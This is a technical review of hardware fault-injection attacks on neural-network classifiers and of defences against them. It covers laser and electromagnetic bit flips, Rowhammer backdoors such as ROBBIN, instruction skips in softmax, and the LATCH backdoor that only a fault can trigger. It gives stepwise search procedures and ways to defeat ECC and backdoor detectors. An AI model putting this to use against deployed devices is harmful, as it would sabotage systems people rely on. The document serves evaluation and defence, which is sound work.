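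The layout of the flash further limits which weights the laser can change. This chip reads 32 bits at a time, so each word holds four weights. Cells at the same position in different words share a line, and the laser affects the line under its spot. If the spot is over the top bit of the first weight in a word, it can change only the top bits of the 1st, 5th and 9th weights and so on. A laser in a fixed position can therefore reach only a quarter of the weights during one inference. The researchers' equipment had a second spot, which raised the share to half.

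Their first complete network identified iris species from four measurements of a flower. It had four neurons in its hidden layer and was 96% accurate. The laser fired each time the processor loaded a weight for that layer, and the researchers repeated the test at many positions along the memory. At the most damaging position, five changed bits reduced accuracy to 30%, about the same as guessing randomly among three species.

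The second network, which had 620 parameters, recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. At the worst position, 25 changed bits lowered its accuracy by 65.5%. At a few positions, the faults slightly improved its accuracy.

Trying every position takes too long for larger networks, so Dumont and colleagues used a simulation to choose the targets. They adapted the standard bit search to the laser:

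1. Rank the bits by the gradient of the loss, as in the original search.
2. Discard every bit that is already 1 or that lies outside the line under the laser.
3. Set the best remaining bit in a software copy of the network.
4. Repeat until 20 bits have changed.

They ran this search for every line and kept the result with the lowest accuracy, which came from the top bit of the second weight in each word. Then they fired the laser only when the processor read one of the 20 selected weights. Changing five bits, 0.1% of the total, reduced accuracy from 92% to 39%. Changing ten reduced it to 25%, and changing the rest had no further effect. These ten chosen bits reduced accuracy slightly more than the 25 bits changed in the test without a simulation.

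The measured accuracy closely followed the simulated accuracy but was slightly lower, perhaps because the laser spot also affected neighbouring cells. An evaluator can therefore do most of the search in software and use the laser to confirm the result, provided the simulation uses the right fault model. A simulation with unrestricted bit flips would have selected some bits that this laser could not change.

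The attack requires extensive access. Dumont and colleagues milled away the chip's packaging to expose the silicon, knew all the weights, and added a signal to the program that told the laser when to fire. They acted as evaluators simulating the worst case. A thief with a stolen device would have to find the right moment without that signal. The researchers expect the main difficulty on other chips to be working out how the flash is organised, rather than the size of the network.

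Each fault lasts for only one read, so the attacker also needs the laser in place for every inference they want to disrupt, and the device works normally again once it leaves the laboratory.

### Electromagnetic pulses and memory chips

In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker holds a small coil above a chip and sends a short burst of current through it. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the chip's circuits, which can corrupt stored data or disturb the processor. The pulse can pass through the packaging, so the attacker doesn't need to open the chip, and the equipment costs less than a laser. Breier and colleagues mounted a low-cost pulse generator on a converted 3D printer, which moved it over the memory chip.

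The researchers first tested 800 positions above the chip. At the most sensitive one, a single pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes. Pulses at the same position damaged the same addresses after restarts and on different days, so an attacker could learn the pattern in advance. The researchers don't report whether a second chip of the same model would show the same pattern.

The chip held only 4 megabytes, less than any of the image classifiers needed, so the researchers divided each network's weights into pieces of up to 4 megabytes. They damaged one piece with a single pulse and ran the network with the other pieces intact. This gave 352 damaged networks. The table shows how often each network's top answer was correct on ImageNet, where random guessing is correct 0.1% of the time.

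| Network and weight format | Pieces | Undamaged | First piece damaged | Middle piece damaged | Last piece damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 3 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 6 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 7 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
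| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 32 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 16 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 64 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 127 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

The accuracy of the floating-point networks collapsed almost regardless of which piece the pulse hit. The one clear exception was the last piece of the 16-bit VGG-11, which contained only 1.4 megabytes of weights. The abstract's figure of around 70% for the 8-bit VGG-11 applies to damage in the middle of the network. The same pulse on the first piece reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

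Breier and colleagues trace the difference to one very large layer. It contains about 103 million weights, or 98 megabytes in 8-bit form, and fills most of the middle pieces. A single piece covers about 4% of the layer, so a pulse that corrupts 15% of the bytes in that piece damages only 0.6% of the layer. The first piece contains all the early convolutional layers, which have few weights and process the image first.

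The number format matters, since the 32-bit version of the same large layer did not survive. But the 8-bit result also depends on size, so it is a poor guide to small devices. An 8-bit VGG-11 fills up to 128 megabytes, over a hundred times the storage of a typical microcontroller. ResNet-18, the smallest of the 8-bit networks, kept at most 6.37% accuracy in the three cases shown. A network small enough for a microcontroller would fit into a single piece, so one pulse could damage all its layers at once.

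SRAM, the type of memory in this experiment, keeps a wrong value until the device overwrites it or loses power, so one pulse can affect every inference until the device next loads its weights. The attacker has to get close to the memory chip before or during start-up, which is feasible on a circuit board with a separate chip for the weights. The damaged networks ran on a separate graphics processor, so the experiment measures only the effect of wrong weights, not how a complete device would react.

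In 2025, Goswami, Chetry, Moorthii and Suri tested something closer to a complete device. According to Breier and colleagues, the team applied pulses to a small hardware platform while it was loading the 8-bit weights of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Lightweight networks lost up to 40% accuracy and larger ones lost less, which supports the view that small networks have less redundancy to absorb the damage.

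The platform stored the weights in FRAM, a memory that keeps its contents without power. Corruption of the stored weights would therefore survive a restart, unlike corruption in SRAM. Breier and colleagues call the bit flips transient but also describe the stored weights as corrupted, so it isn't clear whether Goswami and colleagues observed temporary errors or lasting changes to the stored weights.

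### Rowhammer and DRAM

DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. A program that accesses one row often enough between refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit flips. Later refreshes preserve the wrong value until a program overwrites it.

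An attacker can do this without touching the device, but has to run a program on it. The method works only on DRAM, so it can reach weights on phones, larger edge boards and PCs, but not on a microcontroller that keeps them in flash.

*DeepHammer* demonstrated the complete attack in 2020, using a search that skips bits the attacker cannot flip in memory. Dumont and colleagues note that the target was a PC with an Intel i7 processor.

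Choosing flippable bits isn't enough, because hammering a row flips every weak cell nearby, including those the attacker didn't select. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack planned around all of these flips to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger was a square patch in the corner of an image, and the backdoored network would assign every image with the patch to one class chosen by the attacker.

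The attacker first maps the weak cells by filling rows with zeros or ones, hammering their neighbours and recording what changes. The number of flips varied from run to run when hammering was brief, but it was stable after 500 refresh cycles on all three DDR4 memory modules that the researchers tested. Hammering could flip at least one bit in 7.1% of the pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits) on one module, 36.7% on another and 60.9% on the third.

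The attacker can't choose which bits flip within a page, but can influence which weights the operating system puts there. ROBBIN scores each possible placement of a page of weights p on a page of memory i:

$$r_p[i]=\sum_b\Big(V^{0\to1}_{i,b}\,s^{0\to1}_{p,b}+V^{1\to0}_{i,b}\,s^{1\to0}_{p,b}\Big)$$

V is 1 if hammering flips bit b of that memory page in the given direction, and 0 otherwise. The score s uses the gradient to estimate how much the flip would help the backdoor. The sum treats each flip separately, but several flips together may have a different effect, so the attack tests each of the 20 highest-scoring memory pages by applying all of its flips to a copy of the network and running it. It keeps the page that makes the trigger work most often without lowering normal accuracy below a set limit, then repeats this for the next page of weights.

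An 8-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 occupies 66 pages. Depending on the module, ROBBIN hammered 13 to 16 of them and flipped 70 to 86 bits. The trigger then produced the chosen class about 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. On an 8-bit ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the trigger worked 97.7% of the time and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%.

These success rates overstate the effect of the bit flips, because the patch covers about a tenth of the image and can mislead even an unaltered network. Roy and colleagues report that the patch alone produced the chosen class 62% of the time in the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49% in the 32-bit version. On the same module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

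Unwanted flips seriously disrupted OneFlip, an earlier attack that plans a backdoor with a single flip in a 32-bit network. When Roy and colleagues ran it on their modules, the accuracy of VGG-16 on normal images fell to 52.5% in the worst case. OneFlip plans far fewer flips than ROBBIN but was less reliable on real memory, which shows a weakness in the bit budget S as a measure. For Rowhammer, an evaluator learns more from which cells in the device's memory are weak and how much control the attacker has over where the weights are placed.

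ROBBIN's attacker knows all the weights, has already mapped the memory, and runs programs on the same machine without administrator rights. Roy and colleagues describe this as a threat to cloud and edge computers, but they tested it only on a desktop PC.

### How vulnerable is the memory on edge boards?

Phones and many edge boards use LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM. *Nethammer* (2018) cites reports of Rowhammer flips in LPDDR2, LPDDR3 and LPDDR4. Newer memory has tended to flip after less hammering. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory measurements in which the first flip took about 139,000 row activations in DDR3, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4.

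LPDDR4 chips have a built-in error-correcting code that can repair one wrong bit in each block of 128, according to *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020). The paper found few blocks with a single flip, presumably because the chip had corrected most of them. Blocks with two or three flips were much more common than in DDR3 and DDR4.

The only recent result from an edge board is preliminary. In *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)*, Plin, Fauberteau and Nguyen (2025) used the graphics processor of a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, to hammer its LPDDR4 memory. They ran the test five times, for more than 20 hours each time, and found an average of 1,024 bit flips. They say error correction made such long runs necessary.

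Many of the flips recurred when Plin and colleagues repeated the test, which is evidence against random memory errors. But the flips appeared in blocks of 32 consecutive rows at regular distances, which the researchers suggest may reflect how the memory or the graphics processor organises addresses. Rowhammer flips usually follow the scattered pattern of weak cells, so these flips could have another cause, such as an addressing error. The researchers call for more experiments, and they didn't attack a neural network.

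A remote attacker may have trouble hammering such a board without first running code on it. *Nethammer* caused bit flips by sending a computer large numbers of network packets, but predicted that many small boards, including the Raspberry Pi 3 Model B+, would have network connections too slow for this.

The type of memory on edge boards is therefore vulnerable, but the evidence for an attack on a neural network comes from PCs and graphics cards. An evaluator can't assume that an edge board will have as many bit flips as those machines, because even three DDR4 modules differed greatly. The evaluator has to test the board's own memory with its error correction switched on.

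### How error-correcting memory can fail

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. The common SECDED design corrects one wrong bit and detects two. It allows only certain combinations of data and check bits, called codewords, and any two codewords differ in at least four bits.

After one flip, the stored word differs from the correct codeword in one bit and from any other in at least three, so the memory can identify and repair the flipped bit. After two flips, another codeword may be equally close, so the memory can only report an error. Three flips can leave the word one bit away from a wrong codeword. The memory then flips a fourth bit to match that codeword and returns the wrong data without reporting an error.

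The simpler error-correcting code in LPDDR4 only has to correct single errors, so its codewords can differ in as few as three bits. Two flips can then be enough to make the chip wrongly change a bit that had not flipped. According to *Revisiting RowHammer*, when several bits flip, the chip may correct one of them, do nothing, or corrupt a bit that was previously right.

Recent attacks on graphics cards show how far an attacker can get past this protection. They targeted workstation cards with GDDR6, a fast graphics memory, so they are weak evidence of how easily an edge board would fail. In 2025, Lin and colleagues produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, but one flip in the exponent of a 16-bit floating-point weight lowered the accuracy of five image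 classifiers by 56% to 80%.

NVIDIA recommended switching error correction on, which stopped the attacks known at the time. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed how to hammer the target rows harder. With error correction off, this method produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four card models, up to 23,500 times as many as the first attack. These flips included 387 pairs and 2 triples close enough together to defeat SECDED, assuming that the cards protect data in 16-byte blocks.

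They then turned on error correction in an A6000. About once an hour, the attack caused an error that the card detected but could not correct, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. They also found a triple flip that the card wrongly corrected and passed on as valid data.

Detecting an error did not always stop the attack, because the card took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting a double flip, and programs could use the corrupted data in the meantime. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to gain full control of the host computer, although the attack through detected errors worked only with a common memory protection turned off. The attack produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested or on cards with two other types of memory. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA updated its guidance in August.

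Stronger codes can correct more errors, but they need more memory and may slow the device down. Lin and colleagues report that the existing protection on GDDR6 cards takes up 6.25% of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10%. They suggest that administrators monitor how many errors the card corrects and how often it replaces faulty rows with spare ones, since a sudden rise in either may be a sign of an attack. However, the count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors. The card also replaces a row only after detecting an error it can't correct, so a triple flip that it wrongly corrects doesn't trigger a replacement.

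Codes designed for isolated errors would offer little protection against the electromagnetic pulse that Breier and colleagues used. The pulse corrupted at least 6% of the bits on average, or about eight in every 128. The errors were clustered, so some blocks would have had no errors, but many would have had far more than SECDED can handle. Their chip had no error correction, so the experiment didn't test this directly.

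Another option is to prevent the flips. Most modern DRAM includes target row refresh, which detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around it by also accessing decoy rows. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says it is an open question how well this defence and error correction resist attacks in DDR5.

Roy and colleagues propose keeping the weights out of memory pages with known weak cells. In their test on one module, this restored the 8-bit ResNet-20 to 91% accuracy and reduced the trigger's success to 62%, the same rate as with the patch alone. Avoiding all vulnerable pages would exclude 7.1% of the best module but 60.9% of the worst. The defence also fails if the map of weak cells is incomplete.

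### Checking the weights

A device can also check whether its weights have changed. Breier and colleagues describe two methods. RADAR stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights and checks it while the device is running. For ResNet-18, it detected 96.1% of attacks and required about 1% more computation and 5.6 kilobytes of memory. Two bits can take only four values, so some changes leave the checksum the same. HASHTAG uses cryptographic hashes instead, which make an accidental match much less likely.

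Whether the device detects the attack depends on which copy of the weights it checks. ROBBIN changes only the copy in DRAM, not the file on disk, so reloading the network from disk to inspect it removes the backdoor. A checksum of the copy in DRAM would reveal the changed bytes if the device computes it after the attack.

A laser attack on flash can go undetected even by a check that runs before every inference. Suppose the device reads the byte 00000101 and confirms that its checksum is correct. When the device reads the byte again for the calculation, the laser changes the value read to 10000101. The result is wrong, but the stored byte hasn't changed, so the next check passes too. Dumont and colleagues confirmed that the stored value doesn't change, although they didn't test a device with checksums.

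To catch this fault, the device has to check the value it actually uses. It could copy the weights into working memory and verify them there, but many microcontrollers don't have enough memory. It could also read every weight twice and compare the results, but the laser faults in Dumont and colleagues' tests were perfectly repeatable, so an attacker with good timing could cause the same error in both reads.

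A third option is to check the arithmetic. Consider a layer that multiplies inputs x by weights w and adds the products for each neuron i to obtain a sum y. Before deployment, the developer adds up the weights attached to each input j and stores the total as c. In a correct calculation,

$$\sum_i y_i=\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}x_j=\sum_j c_jx_j,\qquad c_j=\sum_i w_{ij}$$

If the processor reads one weight with an error of Δ, the left side changes by Δ times the input x_j, while the right side stays the same. The two sides still match only if that input is zero, and then the wrong weight has no effect on the result. The comparison has to use the integer sums before the device rounds them to 8 bits. In the hidden layer of the digit network, which has 50 inputs and 10 neurons, the comparison would add 50 multiplications to the original 500.

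None of the experiments described here tested this check on a device under attack. Errors in several weights could cancel out, and a fault that makes the processor skip the comparison would disable the check. Defences that work in simulation may fail on real hardware. In 2023, Dumont and colleagues knew of no specific defence against bit-flip attacks that anyone had evaluated with a laser, a glitch or Rowhammer.

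## Faults in the running inference program

Checks on the weights and the arithmetic only work if the processor executes their instructions correctly. An attacker who disturbs the instructions can make a network give a wrong answer even when its weights and input are correct. The most common fault model is the instruction skip, in which the processor fails to execute an instruction. Other faults corrupt a number in a register, which holds a value the processor is working on.

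### What one missing step does

A convolutional layer with the ReLU activation function computes roughly this:

```
for each filter k:
    for each position p in the image:
        s = bias[k]
        for each input j under the filter:
            s = s + w[k][j] * x[p][j]
        if s < 0: s = 0
        out[k][p] = s
```

Suppose a filter has a bias of 5 and weights of 2 and −1, and the inputs at one position are 3 and 4. The correct sum is 5 + 6 − 4 = 7. If the processor skips the addition of 6, the sum is 1, but the network usually tolerates one wrong value among thousands. If the processor skips the final store, the output keeps its old value, which may be left over from the previous image. If it skips the step that sets the running sum s to the bias, s starts from whatever number the register already held, which may be far larger than 5.

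Skipping a branch can do more damage. A branch is an instruction that sends the processor to another point in the program, such as back to the start of a loop. If the processor skips the branch at the end of the outermost loop, the loop stops early and the layer never applies its remaining filters.

The last step of a classifier is often softmax, which turns the scores z for the classes into probabilities:

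```
total = 0
for each class i:
    e[i] = exp(z[i])
    total = total + e[i]
for each class i:
    p[i] = e[i] / total
```

The table shows the effect of one fault for three classes with scores of 1, 2 and 4, assuming the memory for e initially contains zeros.

| Fault | Probabilities | Predicted class | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | Third | 1 |
| Missing branch: the first loop stops after one round | 1, 0, 0 | First | 1 |
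| Missing addition: the total lacks the third class | 0.27, 0.73, 5.40 | Third | 6.40 |
| Missing store: e stays at zero for the third class | 0.04, 0.11, 0 | Second | 0.16 |

The missing branch is the most useful of these faults to an attacker because it makes the device report the first class with full confidence for every image, with probabilities that still add up to 1. The missing addition produces impossible probabilities but doesn't change the prediction.

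### Experiments on microcontrollers

The first demonstration on a real chip came from Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*. They aimed a laser at an opened 8-bit microcontroller while it computed the activation function of one neuron, and caused exactly one fault each time. With ReLU, the processor skipped a jump and went on to the code that sets the output to zero. With the sigmoid function, it skipped the minus sign in the exponent. An output y then became 1 − y, because

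$$\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The same fault in the tanh function turned y into −y.

One wrong neuron rarely changes a prediction, so the simulations injected several faults at once into the last hidden layer of digit classifiers. To cause a wrong answer more than half the time, an attacker had to disturb at least half of the layer's neurons when the layer used sigmoid or tanh activations, and three quarters when it used ReLU. In a layer of 40 neurons, that means 20 to 30 well-timed faults during a single inference. ReLU may be less sensitive because many of its outputs are already zero.

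Their attack on softmax failed, and the chip returned either invalid values or nothing. Later teams succeeded, as Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues describe in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. In 2022, Fukuda and colleagues used an irregular clock signal to stop the softmax loop after its first iteration on an 8-bit microcontroller, and the device assigned every input to the first class. Lee and colleagues did the same in 2025 on a 32-bit Cortex-M4.

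A single instruction skip elsewhere in the program can also be enough. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used a laser and electromagnetic pulses on a Cortex-M4 running a network with 70,914 parameters that sorted small pictures of clothing into ten categories. Without a fault, the device classified 77% of the 100 test images correctly, while the original model reached 91% on the full test set. Integer overflows caused by the software library may explain part of the gap. They report similar fault results after fixing the overflows.

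Gaine and colleagues first ended the loop over the first layer's 32 filters early. Stopping at the 17th filter had little effect, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 82%. Stopping at the first filter with the laser reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. After some early exits, the device repeated its answer for the previous image because the results of that image's convolution were still in memory. They call this the memory effect. A face recognition lock with this weakness might accept a stranger who steps up right after an authorised person.

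They then disturbed the instruction that stores the bias of a neuron in a later, fully connected layer. In simulation, the processor stored a memory address instead of the bias, and an address is usually a much larger number. Laser faults had a similar effect, while electromagnetic pulses produced other wrong values. The table gives the accuracy after a fault in one neuron's bias or in the ReLU step of the same layer.

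| Target | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Bias of neuron 0 | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Bias of neuron 1 | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Bias of neuron 2 | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Bias of neuron 3 | 28% | 28% | 35% |
| ReLU | 74% | 74% | 61% |

A wrong bias also pushed the predictions towards particular classes. With a fault in the bias of neuron 0, the network classified about half of the images as T-shirts.

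The simulation predicted the laser results almost exactly but missed part of the effect of the electromagnetic pulses. In the ReLU test, the fault was meant to let negative values through. The pulses also set some positive values to zero, which neither the simulation nor the laser did. An evaluator who simulates only instruction skips could therefore underestimate an electromagnetic attack, the cheaper of the two methods. Gaine and colleagues put the cost of their electromagnetic equipment at about €30,000, compared with €100,000 for the laser.

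The damage also depends on how the software library arranges its loops. If a fault skips one branch, the library in these experiments doesn't process any of the remaining filters. In a simulated version that left out only one filter, accuracy fell by up to 20%, depending on the filter. With Arm's optimised CMSIS-NN library, one simulated skip made the network classify 98 of 100 images as T-shirts. An evaluator therefore can't apply a result from one library to another, even if the network and the chip are the same.

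As in the laser tests by Dumont and colleagues, the chip signalled when to fire. Without that signal, an attacker might be able to find the right moment from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

### Faults in commercial accelerators

An attacker usually can't see the program running on a commercial accelerator. In 2025, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues tested Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator for small devices, as a black box. They fired electromagnetic pulses during fully connected and convolutional layers, and 21% of the injections succeeded, according to Hommes and colleagues. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* that Bhasin and Jap's team used several pulses in a row on a small network and didn't study how long the errors lasted.

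Kučerák and colleagues then ran a larger test on the same type of device with three image classifiers. In each trial they fired a single pulse and measured accuracy on 512 images. The pulse came either one second after inference began or one second before, when the model was loaded but the device was idle. The table counts the outcomes of 256 trials for each combination. A small change means accuracy moved by 1 to 50 percentage points, and a collapse means it fell by more than 50.

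| Network | Pulse | No change | Small change | Collapse | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Before inference | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Before inference | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Before inference | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

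A collapse is the most dangerous outcome because the device keeps running and reports no error. After 18% to 31% of the pulses, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. An attacker could therefore disable the network with one pulse and leave. Checking the model only when it loads would not detect this, because a pulse can corrupt it afterwards.

In 12 of the 22 collapses for which full outputs were recorded, the network assigned every image to a single class, though not the same class each time. In the other 10, its scores looked normal and it predicted many different classes, but it agreed with the undamaged network on only about 23% of images. A check for only extreme or constant outputs would miss this second kind of damage.

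Kučerák and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pulse had corrupted the weights, the compiled instructions or the accelerator's settings, since all three stay in the device until the next reload. Nobody outside the manufacturer can establish the fault model of a closed chip, so an evaluator may have to report outcomes instead, such as "wrong until reload".

The percentages come from a position that favours the attacker, which the researchers chose after about 16,000 search trials because pulses there caused many errors and few crashes. When they fired at 2,750 random positions before inference, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. They tested only one device. They also ran no equally long series without pulses, so they can't rule out that other causes contributed to some errors. But two sessions on different days, at another position, gave nearly identical results.

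Object detectors can fail in a similar way. ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk in April, describes thousands of trials on another commercial accelerator. Faults made the system report nonexistent objects with high confidence or miss real ones, while the device kept running normally. The abstract is evidence that such errors are possible, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could cause them.

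On FPGAs, attackers can target argmax, the step that picks the class with the highest score. It compares the scores one by one and keeps the highest so far, so a fault during the right comparison can make it miss the correct class. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) demonstrates this with a single irregular clock pulse. The paper calls the attack targeted, but Hommes and colleagues note that the attacker can choose only which class the device misses, not which class it reports instead. The attacker also has to know the circuit design and control its internal clock.

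### A backdoor that only a fault can trigger

An attacker who has also tampered with the model can use one fault to force a chosen answer. Hommes and colleagues built such an attack, called LATCH, in July 2026. They planted a backdoor triggered by a number inside the network instead of a pattern in the image. The number appears only when a fault corrupts a particular byte of a feature map, the set of values that one layer passes to the next. Without the fault, the network behaves normally.

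The attacker needs access to the model before deployment, perhaps through a role in training or distributing it. After deployment, they must get close enough to the device to inject a fault while it is running, but they don't need network or software access to it. They also need an identical board to practise on.

The attack has three stages:

1. On the practice board, find a fault that changes one byte in a repeatable way. In the convolutional layers, a well-timed pulse set a byte to 127, the largest value of a signed 8-bit integer.
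2. Plant a backdoor that responds to this value in this position. The researchers did so during training by writing the value into the feature map for 10% of the examples and relabelling them as class 7. The network learned to connect the value with that class.
3. On the deployed device, inject the same fault whenever the network should report class 7.

They also planted a backdoor without any training, by changing weights in three layers of a finished digit classifier. After the change, a 127 in the chosen position passes through the network almost undiluted, strongly raises the score for class 7 and lowers all the other scores. The edited network was 97.4% accurate on normal images, about two percentage points below the versions with a trained backdoor, so someone who knew the original accuracy might notice the drop.

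In software tests, the trigger produced class 7 for 99.2% to 100% of images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and for 95.3% to 100% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers then injected real faults into two Cortex-M4 boards, using electromagnetic pulses on one and voltage glitches on the other. Whenever the intended fault occurred, the network output class 7. The table shows how often that fault occurred.

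| Images | Where the fault struck | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Copying one pixel of the input | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| MNIST | First convolutional layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | Second convolutional layer | 17.8% | 100% |
| MNIST | One multiply-and-add instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Second convolutional layer | 5.8% | 100% |

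A single pulse therefore changes the answer at the rate in the table, not at the 100% that the researchers report for the backdoor itself. An attacker who can keep trying still has good odds. For the multiply-and-add instruction, the first successful fault took a median of six attempts, and 76% of first successes came within ten. At the 5.8% rate for CIFAR-10, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. This may be enough to open a lock that allows repeated tries, but is less likely to be enough to make a passing car misread a sign it sees for a second.

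The voltage glitches were far more reliable in the convolutional layers, but they were tested on a different board with a slower clock, so the method may not fully explain the difference. On both boards, the researchers added timing signals to the program, as Gaine and colleagues did.

Separate tests for faults and for backdoors would both miss LATCH. The one-byte fault did not affect the accuracy of a network without the backdoor, and the backdoored network gave normal answers without the fault. A checksum would also miss the backdoor, because the backdoor is already in the file that the manufacturer installs. By contrast, the Rowhammer backdoors described earlier change weights in memory after installation.

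Hommes and colleagues tried four methods for detecting backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest input change that makes the network assign every image to one class, and flags classes where this change is suspiciously small. STRIP blends an incoming image with others and rejects it if the prediction hardly varies, since a trigger would determine the prediction despite the blending. Activation Clustering looks for a separate group of examples in the network's internal values. ABS stimulates individual neurons and checks whether any one of them controls the output.

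| Method | MNIST, input pixel | MNIST, first layer | MNIST, second layer | CIFAR-10, input pixel | CIFAR-10, first layer | CIFAR-10, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Found | Found | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |
| STRIP | Found | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Activation Clustering | Found | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| ABS | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

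The methods did worse when the trigger was deeper in the network. Three of them look for a cause in the input, and the deeper the trigger, the less likely it is that any change to the input has the same effect. Activation Clustering found the second-layer backdoor on MNIST, but it depends on poisoned examples in the training data, and there would be none if the attacker edited the finished weights.

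The researchers also adapted STRIP by injecting the fault while it examined each image. The adapted version detected the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly all normal images. This is expected because the fault makes the network output class 7 for any image, so every image appears to contain a trigger.

This makes the adapted method useless as a filter on a working device, but an evaluator could use the same idea to inspect a model before deployment. The evaluator would run the model on an ordinary computer, set one internal value at a time to 127, and check whether the model then assigns all images to one class. A layer with 5,000 values would require 5,000 runs for each test image, which is feasible for a small network. However, this test would find only triggers that involve setting a single value to 127. Hommes and colleagues also saw faults that changed several bytes at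 once, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to search.

LATCH requires an attacker with unusual access, who can both tamper with the model and inject faults into the device. Anyone who can tamper with the model could instead plant an ordinary backdoor and trigger it with a sticker in front of the camera, which needs no fault equipment. LATCH's advantage is that its trigger isn't visible in the scene or in the device's stored images, so an investigator would find only that the model gave a wrong output for a normal image.

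### Protecting the computation

Some of these attacks have simple remedies. Gaine and colleagues recommend clearing the working memory between inferences, which removes the memory effect. An early exit would still give a wrong answer, but not the previous person's. They also limited each neuron's value after adding the bias. In simulation, this restored the accuracy lost through faults in the first four biases. The limit would not stop LATCH, because 127 is a normal value for a byte.

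For softmax, Fukuda and colleagues proposed starting the total from a random value and checking that the loop has run the right number of times. Another simple check is whether the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with three classes, this check detects the missing addition, which doesn't affect the prediction, and the missing store. It doesn't detect the early exit, because a single probability of 1 also gives the right sum, but counting the loop's iterations does.

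Control-flow integrity extends loop counting to the whole program. The device compares the path the processor takes with the paths the program allows, and raises an alarm if it matches none of them. Gaine and colleagues consider this promising for neural networks, whose long programs contain so many loops that checking each step could slow the device down too much. But the check would miss a fault that changes a number without changing the path, such as one that sets a pixel to zero while the processor copies it.

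Repeating the computation and comparing the results can detect such faults, but it has the same weakness as reading every weight twice: an attacker may cause the same error both times. Some designs therefore add a different random number to each copy and remove it afterwards. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) applies this technique against both fault injection and side-channel analysis. For a multiplication of a and b followed by the addition of c, with a random number r, the identity is

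$$ab+c=\big[(a+r)\,b+c\big]-rb$$

With a = 5, b = 3, c = 2 and r = 7, the right side is (36 + 2) − 21 = 17, the same as 15 + 2. The device repeats the calculation with another r and compares the two results.

Etim, Nampally and colleagues extended the method to neural networks in *Fault Injection Attacks and Countermeasures on TinyML Algorithms*, a paper at the 2026 HOST conference on hardware security. According to Hommes and colleagues, the paper covers the sigmoid function, matrix multiplication and convolution.

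Hommes and colleagues tested random repetition against their own attack on the copying of pixels. The protected program read each pixel twice, compared the values, and checked the stored copy. Out of 500 pulses, 21.4% set off the alarm and none changed a pixel unnoticed. All the pulses came at the same point in the program, so the test doesn't show that other points are safe.

Two faults can still defeat the protection. If both reads return zero, adding and removing random numbers gives zero both times, and the comparison finds no difference. An attacker could also corrupt one copy and skip the comparison. In the tested program, the two faults had to come within 400 nanoseconds of each other, but the researchers' equipment needed 800 nanoseconds to recover between pulses. They note that other equipment on the market is fast enough.

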